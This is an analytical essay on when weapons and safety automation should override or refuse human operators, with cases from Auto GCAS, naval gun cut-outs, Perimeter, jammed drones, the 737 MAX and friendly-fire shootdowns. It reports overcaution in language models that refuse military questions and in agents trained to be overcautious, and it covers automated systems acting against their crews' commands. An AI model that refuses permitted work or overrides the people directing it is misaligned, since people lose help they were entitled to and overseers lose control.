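People often resist an intervention before they know whether it is justified. In *Driver behavior following an automatic steering intervention*, Fricke, Schieben and colleagues (2015) put 40 drivers through an unavoidable collision in a simulator. The first time the car steered itself, most drivers gripped the wheel tightly or steered against the car. An officer might similarly try to cancel a weapon's refusal by reflex, which is a reason to require a second person to agree to the cancellation.

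In an early Tsukuba experiment, many drivers gave poor ratings to hard protection, which they could not override, even though it could prevent crashes. In *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, Inagaki (2011) also notes that drivers sometimes prefer soft protection despite its imperfections. Military users might likewise reject or disable a refusal function that they could not reverse. A weaker function that they left on would then protect more people.

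The opposite danger is that people stop checking for themselves. Itoh describes an experiment in which distracted drivers followed a car that braked very hard. They crashed in 10 of 200 trials without an alarm, in 3 when the alarm sounded at the time they would usually brake, and in none when it sounded earlier. But previous research had found that early alarms led some drivers to wait for the alarm instead of watching for danger, and these drivers braked much later when it failed. The support that prevents the most accidents when it works may therefore also leave people least prepared for its failure.

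Japanese regulators had a similar worry about automatic emergency braking, and at first it was designed only to reduce the damage from a crash. Inagaki thought the worry was probably exaggerated, because drivers rarely experience emergency braking, have only seconds to benefit from relying on it, and would be risking their own lives. His argument is weaker for weapons, since a commander who skipped a check because the munition could recognise hospitals would save time and put other people's lives at risk.

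### Robots that explain a refusal

In a 2017 Scientific American article, *The Case for Robot Disobedience*, the roboticists Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz argued for robots that can refuse instructions. Other researchers call this "intelligent disobedience", a term also used for guide dogs. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) applied the idea to an elderly care home.

In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) had 54 people rate a robot's possible responses to risky requests. In one scene, a supervisor asks the robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot can comply, express worry about the danger, or decline and offer to fetch a dolly. Participants rated refusals that offered a safer alternative as the safest and most trustworthy, and refusals that expressed concern as the most empathetic.

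A weapon's equivalent of fetching the dolly would be to suggest a smaller bomb, which could also get a commander out of the safety trap. Offering an alternative is harder thirty seconds before impact, when the only choices left may be to strike or divert.

Kuzmenko and Shvai also used the ratings to build a simulated workplace and trained software to act in it. Preventing the software from choosing risky actions eliminated unsafe obedience, but the safer training methods tended to make it overcautious. The simulated people's trust followed formulas fitted to the ratings, so the results do not show how real colleagues would respond to months of unnecessary refusals.

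*Rebellion and Disobedience as Useful Tools in Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2022) describes a simpler case, in which a person uses a handheld robot to lay red and black tiles in a pattern. When the person reaches for one black tile too many, the robot refuses to pick it up and points to the red stack. The robot has the correct pattern, so it can safely refuse. A red cross detected by a munition is a much less reliable basis for refusing a command, because the cross may be fake.

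*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* argues that a machine's ability to refuse is meaningless unless it can also give considered reasons. This claim seems too strong for weapons, since an unexplained refusal could still save a hospital. But without reasons, people cannot tell a good refusal from a false alarm, so they cannot sensibly decide whether to reverse it.

### How often language models decline military questions

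Language models can refuse without any written override condition. Two 2026 tests found very different refusal rates. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of 20 models on military rules and conduct, the highest refusal rate was 1.7%, or nine questions. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) tested 31 general-purpose models on another set of military questions. On one part of that set, DeepSeek R1 answered the largest share, 66.7%, and GPT-5 Nano the smallest, 1.5%.

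DeepSeek R1 refused 1.3% of the questions in *ARMOR 2025* but left a third unanswered in the other test. The gap is partly because the second figure includes evasive replies, blank outputs and cases where the model lacked the necessary information. The choice of questions probably matters too. A military buyer therefore cannot rely on any single refusal rate, and companies have since released newer models.

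A low average refusal rate can also hide a serious problem. The few refusals in *ARMOR 2025* tended to concern high-consequence matters, such as when troops may attack and how to treat detainees. A model that declines to explain the rules on detainees may leave a soldier without advice that would have protected them. These tests measured answers to questions, so they do not show how often a model controlling a weapon would refuse an order to attack.

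### Should a robot be able to refuse an unethical order?

In *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, Moshkina and Arkin asked this question in an online survey that closed in October 2007. They analysed 430 responses and grouped respondents by experience. One person could belong to several groups.

| Group | People | Agree that a robot may refuse | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 430 | 59% | 25% |
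| Robotics researchers | 234 | 56% | 26% |
| Military experience | 127 | 60% | 27% |
| Policymaking experience | 69 | 49% | 36% |
| General public | 116 | 66% | 22% |

Moshkina and Arkin concluded that most participants considered ethical behaviour more important than human control. That conclusion is less secure because the question described the order as "unethical", which presupposes that the robot was right. Someone could accept such a refusal and still oppose a weapon that sometimes refuses an order because it has mistaken a red awning for a hospital. The question also covered only refusal, so agreeing does not imply support for a robot that shoots after a commander has told it to hold fire.

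Despite the support for refusal, only 33% of respondents, on average across several kinds of warfare, accepted autonomous robots that could take human life. Two-thirds wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers. If an autonomous robot killed someone by mistake, 77% would hold senior military authorities significantly responsible and 71% the designer, and 41% would also blame the robot.

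The sample was not representative. Moshkina and Arkin recruited interested volunteers through robotics conferences, magazines, online groups and talks. Of the 268 state legislators they emailed directly, 13 replied. Many people who dropped out did so when the questions turned to lethal robots, which suggests that some of the most uncomfortable people are missing from the results. *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous* (2015) warns that emotional wording and humanlike descriptions of robots can also bias such surveys, and the phrase "refusing an unethical order" is somewhat emotional and humanlike.

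More recent surveys asked about trust in AI rather than refusal. In Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country survey, about 46% of people agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans. Those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points in Kahn and colleagues' young public sample, but among the West Point cadets in 2025, those who disagreed were ahead by 6.9 points. Future officers may be harder to persuade than other young people that a machine should overrule them. They could still reasonably want one as a backstop, since a machine that is less accurate overall may catch errors that people miss.

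### From the laboratory to combat

Nobody died when a participant misidentified an aircraft. Higher stakes might make people more careful, and Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people trusted algorithms less as the stakes rose. But fear of blame could also distort their decisions. Kahn and colleagues point to evidence that people judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action. An officer might therefore let a weapon's mistaken refusal to fire stand, even with a missile approaching the ship, for fear of being responsible for destroying an airliner.

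The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, while air defence crews may watch screens for hours with nothing to shoot at. The crews' equipment should also be wrong far less often than advice that is right or wrong at random, but this reliability could make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The cadets' 8% may therefore be too low for tired operators who have seen a system work hundreds of times.

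The cadets also answered alone, with no superior demanding a strike. A junior officer who agreed with a weapon's refusal to strike might still help to cancel the refusal if a colonel demanded it. Requiring two people to reverse a refusal would then be a weaker safeguard, because the second person's agreement would add little independent judgment.

In the driving experiments, no one was trying to make the system fail. Letting the system take over lost its advantage when the hazards were ones it was not designed for, and an enemy who knew a weapon's override condition would try to create such hazards.

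## The service record of systems that act without or against the operator

Since 2014, US Air Force fighter jets have carried software that takes control from the pilot when the jet is about to hit the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) fires no weapon, but it has a long public record of overriding trained pilots in real danger, under a condition that engineers set in advance.

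In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another jet shouted over the radio for the student to recover (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

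### Preventing crashes comes last

Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*, list three requirements in order of priority:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not cause an accident.
2. **Do not interfere.** It must not stop the pilot from carrying out the mission.
3. **Prevent collisions.** It must keep the aircraft from hitting the ground.

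If a recovery might break either of the first two requirements, the system goes inactive, even though its purpose is to prevent collisions. Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, states the first requirement more exactly: the software may move the aircraft only with reasonable certainty that this will not make matters worse.

The order reflects the failure of earlier warning systems. Those systems had to warn pilots early enough to react, so they often sounded when there was no danger, and pilots learned to ignore them. Pilots can also switch Auto GCAS off, and a version that interfered too often would give no protection once they did.

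The same order of priorities in a munition would rank avoiding a hospital below not interfering with the attack. That is much harder to defend, because the patients would be at risk if the munition failed to divert, whereas a missed recovery endangers the pilot.

### How the aircraft predicts a crash

Auto GCAS repeats the following calculation throughout the flight:

1. It locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain, using the navigation system.
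2. It scans the map ahead in a fan shape that bends into a turn, or in an octagon if the aircraft is diving steeply. It divides this area into strips and keeps the highest point in each, which gives a side view of the ground.
3. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now: a roll to wings level, a pull-up at five times the force of gravity, and a climb.
4. If any part of that path touches the ground profile, it requests a recovery. Separate monitors check that the equipment is healthy enough to carry it out.

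The software therefore tests whether the aircraft can still escape. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the *constraint set*, which contains every state that currently breaks no safety rule, from the smaller *safe set*, which contains the states from which the controller can keep obeying the rules. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because it can no longer avoid the crash.

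A munition leaves its safe set when it passes the last point from which it can still avoid the hospital and reach an empty field. The hypothetical munition approximates that point by ending its rule ten seconds before impact. Software like Auto GCAS could calculate that point from the munition's height, speed and ability to turn.

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that the calculation uses no machine learning. Hobbs and colleagues add that this type of monitor works the same way whether a person or a complex AI is flying, so engineers can verify it separately. This is a good argument for putting a short, fixed override around a complicated targeting system. But the monitor still needs a trigger it can measure, and terrain is much easier to map in advance than the people inside a building.

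### Why it waits

The developers of Auto GCAS wanted it to start a recovery late enough that pilots would not consider it a nuisance. To find that point, test pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached their own limit, and rated their anxiety. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, describe the resulting *nuisance budget*, the time within which Auto GCAS has to act. It runs from the moment when a recovery would stop seeming premature to the last moment when the aircraft's hardest possible recovery would clear the ground.

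The engineers measured the margin in seconds because a height that is safe in a shallow descent can be fatal in a steep dive. Skoog planned to start the flight tests with at least four seconds to spare, then reduce the margin to three, two and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping earlier if the crew became uncomfortable.

Waiting also gives the pilot the most time to recover without help. The same reasoning favours a late final check on a munition, but waiting leaves little room for error in the map or the predicted path.

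### How the pilot can cancel it

During early development, the test team let the pilot overrule the recovery at any time by moving the stick. They found that pushing it the wrong way for 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of height. They then locked out the pilot's control of roll and yaw during a recovery, but still let the pilot pull up harder within limits. A separate switch at the base of the stick cancelled the recovery.

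This arrangement blocks reflexive responses but allows deliberate ones. It would have suited the drivers in Fricke and colleagues' simulator, who mostly resisted the car's first intervention. A weapon could likewise require a distinct cancel command, so that an officer could not accidentally reverse a refusal by repeating the original order.

### Aircraft and pilots saved

The Air Force said in 2022 that the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) had saved 12 F-16s and three F-22s, and The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) still uses those figures. *Auto GCAS*, a page from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, lists 13 pilots saved in the 12 F-16s. The F-22 has one seat, so the highest total is 15 aircraft and 16 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives lower totals of 11 aircraft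 and 12 pilots.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a save. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes all three F-22 cases. In the December 2016 case, the software only sounded an alert, and the pilot recovered the aircraft. The Air Force Safety Center counted it as a save because the pilot was disoriented and would otherwise probably have dropped below the permitted height or hit the water. Lockheed Martin, citing a Pentagon safety office, accepted only the June 2020 Alaska case.

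Even a genuine recovery can be hard to attribute. According to Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, the instructor in the 2016 case did not know at first whether the software or the student had pulled the jet out of its dive. The cockpit display recording showed which it was. A weapon's log would need to be at least as good as that recording, because a munition that diverts usually destroys itself and leaves nothing for investigators to inspect.

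Shapiro also reports that the Air Force expected the system to save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the remaining life of the F-16 fleet. It has already saved more pilots than that. The system may have worked better than expected, but pilots may also have flown closer to the ground because they trusted it. Lyons and colleagues warned of this danger. They also worried that pilots could judge how much further to dive by watching two arrows on the display that move together as a recovery approaches. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017) found that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately, but that the display could change how they flew.

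In one of the first saves, Air Force Magazine reported, a pilot was diving to fire at a ground target when the software pulled the jet up a split second before it would have hit the ground. The software had in effect broken off an attack, though to protect the attacker. Almost every pilot would approve afterwards, because nobody on a normal mission intends to hit the ground, but a commander may have intended the strike that a weapon cancels.

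### Unwanted activations and crashes it did not prevent

These counts of saves omit unwanted activations in service. The Air Force's development tests recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, but testers provoked those recoveries, so they mainly show that the software acts when it should. Showing that it stays inactive at other times requires ordinary flying. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) reports that one Navy squadron made 16 flights over desert and mountains to check a related system for false activations.

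*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports few unwanted activations in light civilian aircraft, but over only about 61 flight hours. Even zero unwanted activations in that time would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate was below about one every 20 hours.

Auto GCAS also failed to protect some aircraft. In 2023 an F-16 in South Korea partly lost electrical power 11 seconds after take-off. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the failures that followed disabled both the main navigation system and Auto GCAS, and the jet crashed. An override that shares a power supply or sensor with the system it protects can stop working just when people need it. If it fails without warning, they may rely on protection they no longer have.

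Another F-16 crashed in Michigan in December 2020 after its pilot had trouble with the GPS and then flew into cloud. The U.S. Air Force Accident Investigation Board (2021) blamed the pilot's failure to recover from disorientation. Auto GCAS is meant to prevent this kind of accident, but the crash is evidence against the software only if it was installed and working on the jet. Popular Science reported about two years later that roughly a third of F-16s did not have it.

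The US Navy admitted that automatic recovery could have prevented several fatal crashes over two decades among its F/A-18s, which lacked it. The jets had warnings, but an unconscious pilot cannot respond to one. Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the Navy will begin fitting Auto GCAS to its newer F/A-18s.

Poor statistics had delayed the Air Force's version too. The Air Force halted the programme in the 1990s. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the data and found that the study he had received counted accidents without dividing them by flying hours, Shapiro writes. Once Mapes added the hours, the case for the system became clear. Anyone assessing the system now needs to know how often it activated, how often pilots cancelled it, and how long it was inactive. Outsiders also know little about its design. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance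 System Design* (2025) found no unclassified study that sets out a complete framework for such a system.

### Guns that will not fire at their own ship

Naval guns have long had a much simpler override that withholds fire. A *firing cut-out* breaks the firing circuit whenever the barrel points at part of the ship, such as a mast, even if the gunner is holding down the trigger. Engineers set the blocked zones for each ship, traditionally by shaping a metal cam that turns with the gun, and must revise them if a shipyard adds a new structure. Some bomber turrets in the Second World War used similar devices to protect the aircraft's own tail.

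These cut-outs provoke little argument because they measure only the angle of the gun, which an enemy cannot change by painting a symbol or sending a false message. A mistaken block usually causes a moment's delay, and the gunner can turn the gun or use another. But a cut-out protects only what its designers included, so it will not stop a shell from hitting a fishing boat beyond the ship's rail.

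Torpedoes need a safeguard that works after launch. In October 1944 the American submarine USS Tang sank after one of its own torpedoes circled back and hit it. Later torpedoes carried devices that shut them down if they turned too far from their launch course. Such a device stops a human-ordered attack without having to identify the target.

### Defences that fire without approval of each shot

Some defensive weapons can fire without approval for each shot because an attack may be over before a person can respond. The Phalanx gun on American warships searches for incoming missiles by radar, tracks them and, in automatic mode, opens fire. Its crew decides when to turn that mode on and which speeds, distances and directions count as a threat. The crew can also order it to hold fire. In January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a missile that Houthi forces in Yemen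 had launched. The missile was reportedly about a mile away and could have reached the ship in roughly six seconds.

The Aegis system on American destroyers and cruisers lets crews write more detailed rules. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes how a ship's officers write "doctrine statements" that set how the system treats objects with a given speed, height, course and identity. Under most settings, a person still has to approve a launch. Under the most automatic setting, the ship fires at anything that fits the rule unless someone intervenes, and a key-operated switch can block every launch.

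Israel's Trophy system defends tanks automatically. Its radar detects an approaching rocket, its computer works out whether the rocket will hit the tank, and the system fires a burst of metal fragments only if a hit is expected. This could hurt nearby soldiers on foot, so commanders have to plan where those soldiers stand or switch the system off. The Patriot air defence system also has an automatic mode, which played a part in the deaths of allied aircrew in 2003.

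These weapons show that armed forces accept automatic fire when the target is a fast object on a threatening course and people have limited when and where the weapon may fire. They provide almost no evidence for letting a weapon fire against an order, because commanders have waived approval beforehand and a hold order still stops the weapon. In practice, the crew may not have time to stop it. During the Gulf War in February 1991, the frigate USS Jarrett's Phalanx fired at chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting strips that the nearby battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse an incoming missile. Several rounds struck the Missouri before anyone could have corrected the error.

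### Perimeter

The Soviet Union reportedly put Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, on duty in 1985. The system was meant to guarantee retaliation if a nuclear attack killed the country's leaders before they could order a launch. Much of the public account comes from Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet missile officer, and from the American writers Bruce Blair and David Hoffman.

In Yarynich's account, the leadership first had to activate the system during a crisis. Sensors then had to detect signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as light, shaking and radiation, and contact with the military's General Staff had to be lost. Authority would then pass to a few duty officers in a protected bunker, who could launch command rockets. These rockets would fly across the country, transmitting launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

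Sources disagree mainly about the role of those officers. Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) reports that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system but rejected it. But some former Soviet officials told American interviewers that sensor readings alone could trigger a launch. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, but its current rules are secret.

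If Yarynich was right, Perimeter delegates a human decision to other humans. It still resembles an override to fire, because it replaces a missing approval with conditions that leaders set in advance. Its designers seem to have recognised the danger of treating lost contact as permission to fire. Losing contact was only one of the conditions, so jamming alone would not have met them all.

Yarynich argued that Perimeter made war less likely, since leaders who were sure of retaliation could wait instead of launching on a doubtful warning. This is a serious argument, but the Soviets kept the system secret, and it could not deter enemies who did not know about it. The absence of an accidental launch is also weak evidence of safety. If leaders have rarely or never activated Perimeter, most of its years on duty did not test how it behaves when activated.

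### Drones that continue after losing their link

In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a small attack drone and its operator. Hills or buildings can also block the signal as a low-flying drone dives. Ukrainian and Russian forces have therefore used *terminal guidance*, in which the operator marks a vehicle or other target on the video screen and software on the drone follows the target's shape for the last part of the flight. The software typically takes over several hundred metres from the target, and sometimes a kilometre or more away.

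Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, wrote in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20% to about 70–80%. That explains why armies want the technology, but a higher hit rate does not mean that the drones hit the right targets.

An operator with a working link can usually release the target or steer away. The American company AeroVironment advertises a "wave-off" function for its Switchblade munition that lets an operator abandon an attack shortly before impact. When jamming cuts the link, the drone continues the attack the operator chose, and an abort order cannot reach it. A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour takes 36 seconds to cover its last kilometre, which is long enough for a soldier to surrender or a civilian car to pull up beside the target. Designers could reduce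 the danger by making the drone abandon the attack if its tracking becomes uncertain or a short time limit expires.

Reports of drones that choose their own targets are less certain. A United Nations panel wrote in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones and other munitions programmed to attack without a data link. The panel did not establish that a drone had chosen and killed a person by itself, and the manufacturer denied that the Kargu-2 worked that way. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets with AI. The agency has access to wreckage, but it also has reasons to emphasise the threat because Ukraine is at war with Russia.

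Jamming that prevents an operator from aborting an attack usually cuts off the video feed too, so nobody may learn whether the drone hit the marked vehicle, a different one or nothing. Manufacturers and armies can publish footage of successful strikes, but failures may leave no footage.

### Triggers, time and reversibility

| System | Trigger | Time for a decision | Result of acting wrongly | Can a person stop it? |
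|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Predicted recovery path touches mapped ground | Seconds | Usually a brief interruption | Yes |
| Gun cut-out | Barrel points into a fixed zone | Almost none | A delayed shot | The gunner can turn the gun |
| Automatic defences | Radar track matches a set speed and course | Seconds | May hit a friendly aircraft or ship | Yes, if there is time |
| Perimeter, as reported | Activation in a crisis, signs of nuclear explosions and lost contact | Minutes or longer | Nuclear war | Probably, through duty officers |
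| Drone with a marked target | Link fails after the operator's choice | Seconds | May hit a person or object that was not the target | No, unless the link returns |

Auto GCAS and gun cut-outs are the only systems here that routinely act against a person's live input. Both interrupt a dangerous action that the person can normally resume soon afterwards. Their triggers are physical quantities that engineers can measure in advance. The hypothetical munition's diversion has a similar purpose, but its trigger is easier to fake, and diverting uses up the weapon.

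In systems that attack, short decision times have led people to give approval earlier, but not to let the weapon reject a later order to stop. Perimeter's trigger was the hardest to measure, and a mistaken launch would have been the worst possible error. Most accounts say its designers added more conditions and kept people at the final step, even though those people might have had only minutes to decide.

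## Accident investigations: when the machine or the human should have prevailed

The best-documented case of an override going wrong involved Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. Its software could move the aircraft's controls without the pilots' approval, as automatic ground collision avoidance can in fighter jets. Two of these aircraft crashed. Lion Air Flight 610 went down in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 157, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

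Accident investigators can often reconstruct what people ordered, what the sensors recorded and whether the human or the machine prevailed. Their findings provide a rough test of override conditions, which is whether a rule that someone could have written beforehand would have prevented the accident.

### One faulty sensor against two pilots

The software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was meant to improve the aircraft's handling when its nose was high. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If its reading was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The pilots could interrupt it with a thumb switch, but it could start again five seconds after they let go. Pulling back on the control column did not stop it.

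On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right one because a workshop had miscalibrated it. The pilots were trying to climb, but MCAS kept pushing the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, and the aircraft soon dived into the sea.

According to World of Aviation, Indonesian investigators identified these contributing factors in the Lion Air crash: MCAS relied on one sensor, the manuals and training gave crews no guidance on MCAS, and Boeing had not correctly enabled an alert for conflicting sensor readings. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing had also followed official guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer.

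Another crew had survived the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight by switching off power to the motor that MCAS used. After landing, they reported some malfunctions but did not mention the switches. A weapon's record has to be more complete, because if a munition diverts wrongly, every crew with the same model needs to hear about it before the next strike.

By the time of the second crash, Boeing had told pilots about the switches that cut off MCAS, and the Ethiopian crew used them. But the switches also cut off the pilots' powered control of the tail, and the aircraft was flying too fast for them to adjust the tail by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopian investigators named MCAS's repeated commands as the probable cause, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The US National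 Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2023) objected that their report paid too little attention to human performance.

Even if the crew made mistakes, a human command that reverses an override should cancel only that override. For example, an officer who cancels a munition's hospital rule should still be able to abort the strike.

Boeing (2019) later changed MCAS so that it activates only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and is limited so that pilots can overcome it with the control column. The first change alone would probably have prevented both crashes, since the sensors disagreed by more than 20 degrees each time.

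Doing nothing when sensors disagree is a good default for MCAS because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. The same rule suits an override to fire, because the weapon would not fire if its sensors disagreed. It suits an override to withhold fire less well, because requiring two detectors to agree before stopping a strike lets more strikes on protected targets go ahead.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

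During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. Ten days later, another Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey blames both on a form of control that gives people only a short time to veto an attack, though that explanation doesn't fit either case perfectly.

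In the first case, the software proposed the wrong target and the crew accepted it. Britain's board of inquiry found that the Patriot had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The classification criteria were broad enough to cover such missiles worldwide, rather than tailored to the threat from Iraq. The battery sent the jet an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed.

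The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms. They could not see the wider air picture because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone, though the crew still decided whether to fire.

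The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Narrower criteria or a short mandatory delay might therefore have saved the aircraft. A delay would be dangerous against a real anti-radiation missile, but Iraq was not known to pose much of that threat.

The F/A-18 case is closer to a weapon firing without approval. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, the Patriot's radar showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, possibly because of interference between nearby radars. The crew followed an order to ready the launchers without intending to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and launched.

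This Patriot did not override a hold-fire order, because nobody had given one. The fault was that readying a launcher also gave the system permission to shoot. Requiring a separate confirmation after any change in the launchers' status would have separated the two steps. Checking the track with a second radar might also have exposed the phantom missile, unless the same interference affected both radars.

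A US Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots had engaged nine ballistic missiles. If every flight had passed a battery and the software had misclassified one in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false missiles, compared with nine real ones. The task force found that the Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust its software. That arrangement suits a heavy missile attack much better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

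### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iranian airliner took off from a nearby airport that the military also used. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter. Men in the ship's control room reported that it was descending towards them and speeding up. The captain ordered two missiles fired, and all 290 people on the airliner died.

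The ship's Aegis system had recorded the opposite. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the aircraft was climbing steadily, had passed 12,000 feet, and was transmitting a civilian code. The crew had also linked the aircraft to a military code, which probably came from an Iranian fighter on the ground at the airport the aircraft had left.

Fogarty thought that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major role. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, similarly writes that investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. But the displays did not show directly whether an aircraft was climbing, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings. The system had also changed the airliner's track number and reused the old one for a distant aircraft that was descending. Later analysts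 proposed that this added to the confusion, because a query about the old number may have brought up the wrong aircraft.

An override condition could have blocked a launch at any aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code inside a civilian air corridor. Iran Air Flight 655 met all three tests when the USS Vincennes shot it down in July 1988, so the rule would have stopped the missiles. But an enemy pilot could meet them too. Fourteen months earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors after the ship failed to defend itself, so any captain in the Gulf in 1988 would have wanted a way around such a rule.

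A soft override would have been enough here if it had made the crew look again. The airliner was in the air for about seven minutes before the ship fired. In that time, Aegis could have displayed "target climbing" in large letters and required the captain and another officer to acknowledge it. Under stress, they might still have dismissed the warning, but it would have taken a few seconds and left the ship able to defend itself.

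### Friendly aircraft that looked like enemies

In April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people on board. The pilots had flown past the helicopters and mistaken them for Iraqi Hinds. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) explains that one controller on an American radar plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but the controller talking to the fighters from the same plane did not know this. One official investigation counted 130 human errors that helped cause the shootdown.

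The pilots mistook the helicopters for hostile ones, and the fighters' electronics did not reliably identify them as friendly either, partly because the Black Hawks were using an identification code meant for flights outside the zone. A rule that blocked a launch only after a correct reply would therefore not have stopped the missiles. The radar plane's screens had shown friendly helicopters in the area. To work, the rule would have needed a data link to block the fighters from firing near any friendly track on the radar plane's screens.

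Better data links have not ended friendly-fire accidents. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea after its crew mistook the jet for an anti-ship missile. Both aviators ejected and survived. Navy investigators judged the captain's decision wrong given all the information available, but they also found long-running faults in the systems the ship used to identify friendly aircraft. An override rule that depended on those systems would have been subject to the same faults.

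*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009 in which radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. Ramos authorised fire, and two American Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks that AI which combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but opposes letting a machine make the decision. Such AI would have helped only if it had a source that the platoon lacked, such as a reliable position signal from each friendly soldier. The three reports did not contradict each other, so software that processed only those reports would probably also have indicated an enemy position.

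### Überlingen and the rule about whom to obey

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were on course to collide over Überlingen in southern Germany. The conflict between two authorities developed in less than a minute:

1. With 43 seconds left, a Swiss air traffic controller told the Tupolev to descend.
2. Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems on the two aircraft, which coordinate so that one climbs while the other descends, told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.
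3. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller and the Boeing's crew obeyed the machine, so both descended.
4. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

The aircraft collided because the Boeing crew followed its machine while the Tupolev crew followed the controller. If both crews had followed their machines, the aircraft would have moved apart. If both had ignored them, the Tupolev would probably have passed below the Boeing, because the controller had not told the Boeing to change height. The controller could not see the machines' instructions, and was handling the traffic alone while colleagues rested and technicians worked on the equipment.

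The German investigators found that the rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual gave the controller's instructions more weight than those of the collision-avoidance system. Two airliners had nearly collided in a similar way in Japan in January 2001, when one crew followed a controller's mistaken instruction and the other followed its collision-avoidance system.

The International Civil Aviation Organization then stated explicitly that pilots must follow the system's instruction even if it conflicts with the controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Later software is also better at detecting that the other aircraft is moving the wrong way, and can reverse its advice. A written rule would very probably have prevented this collision if both crews had known and trusted it.

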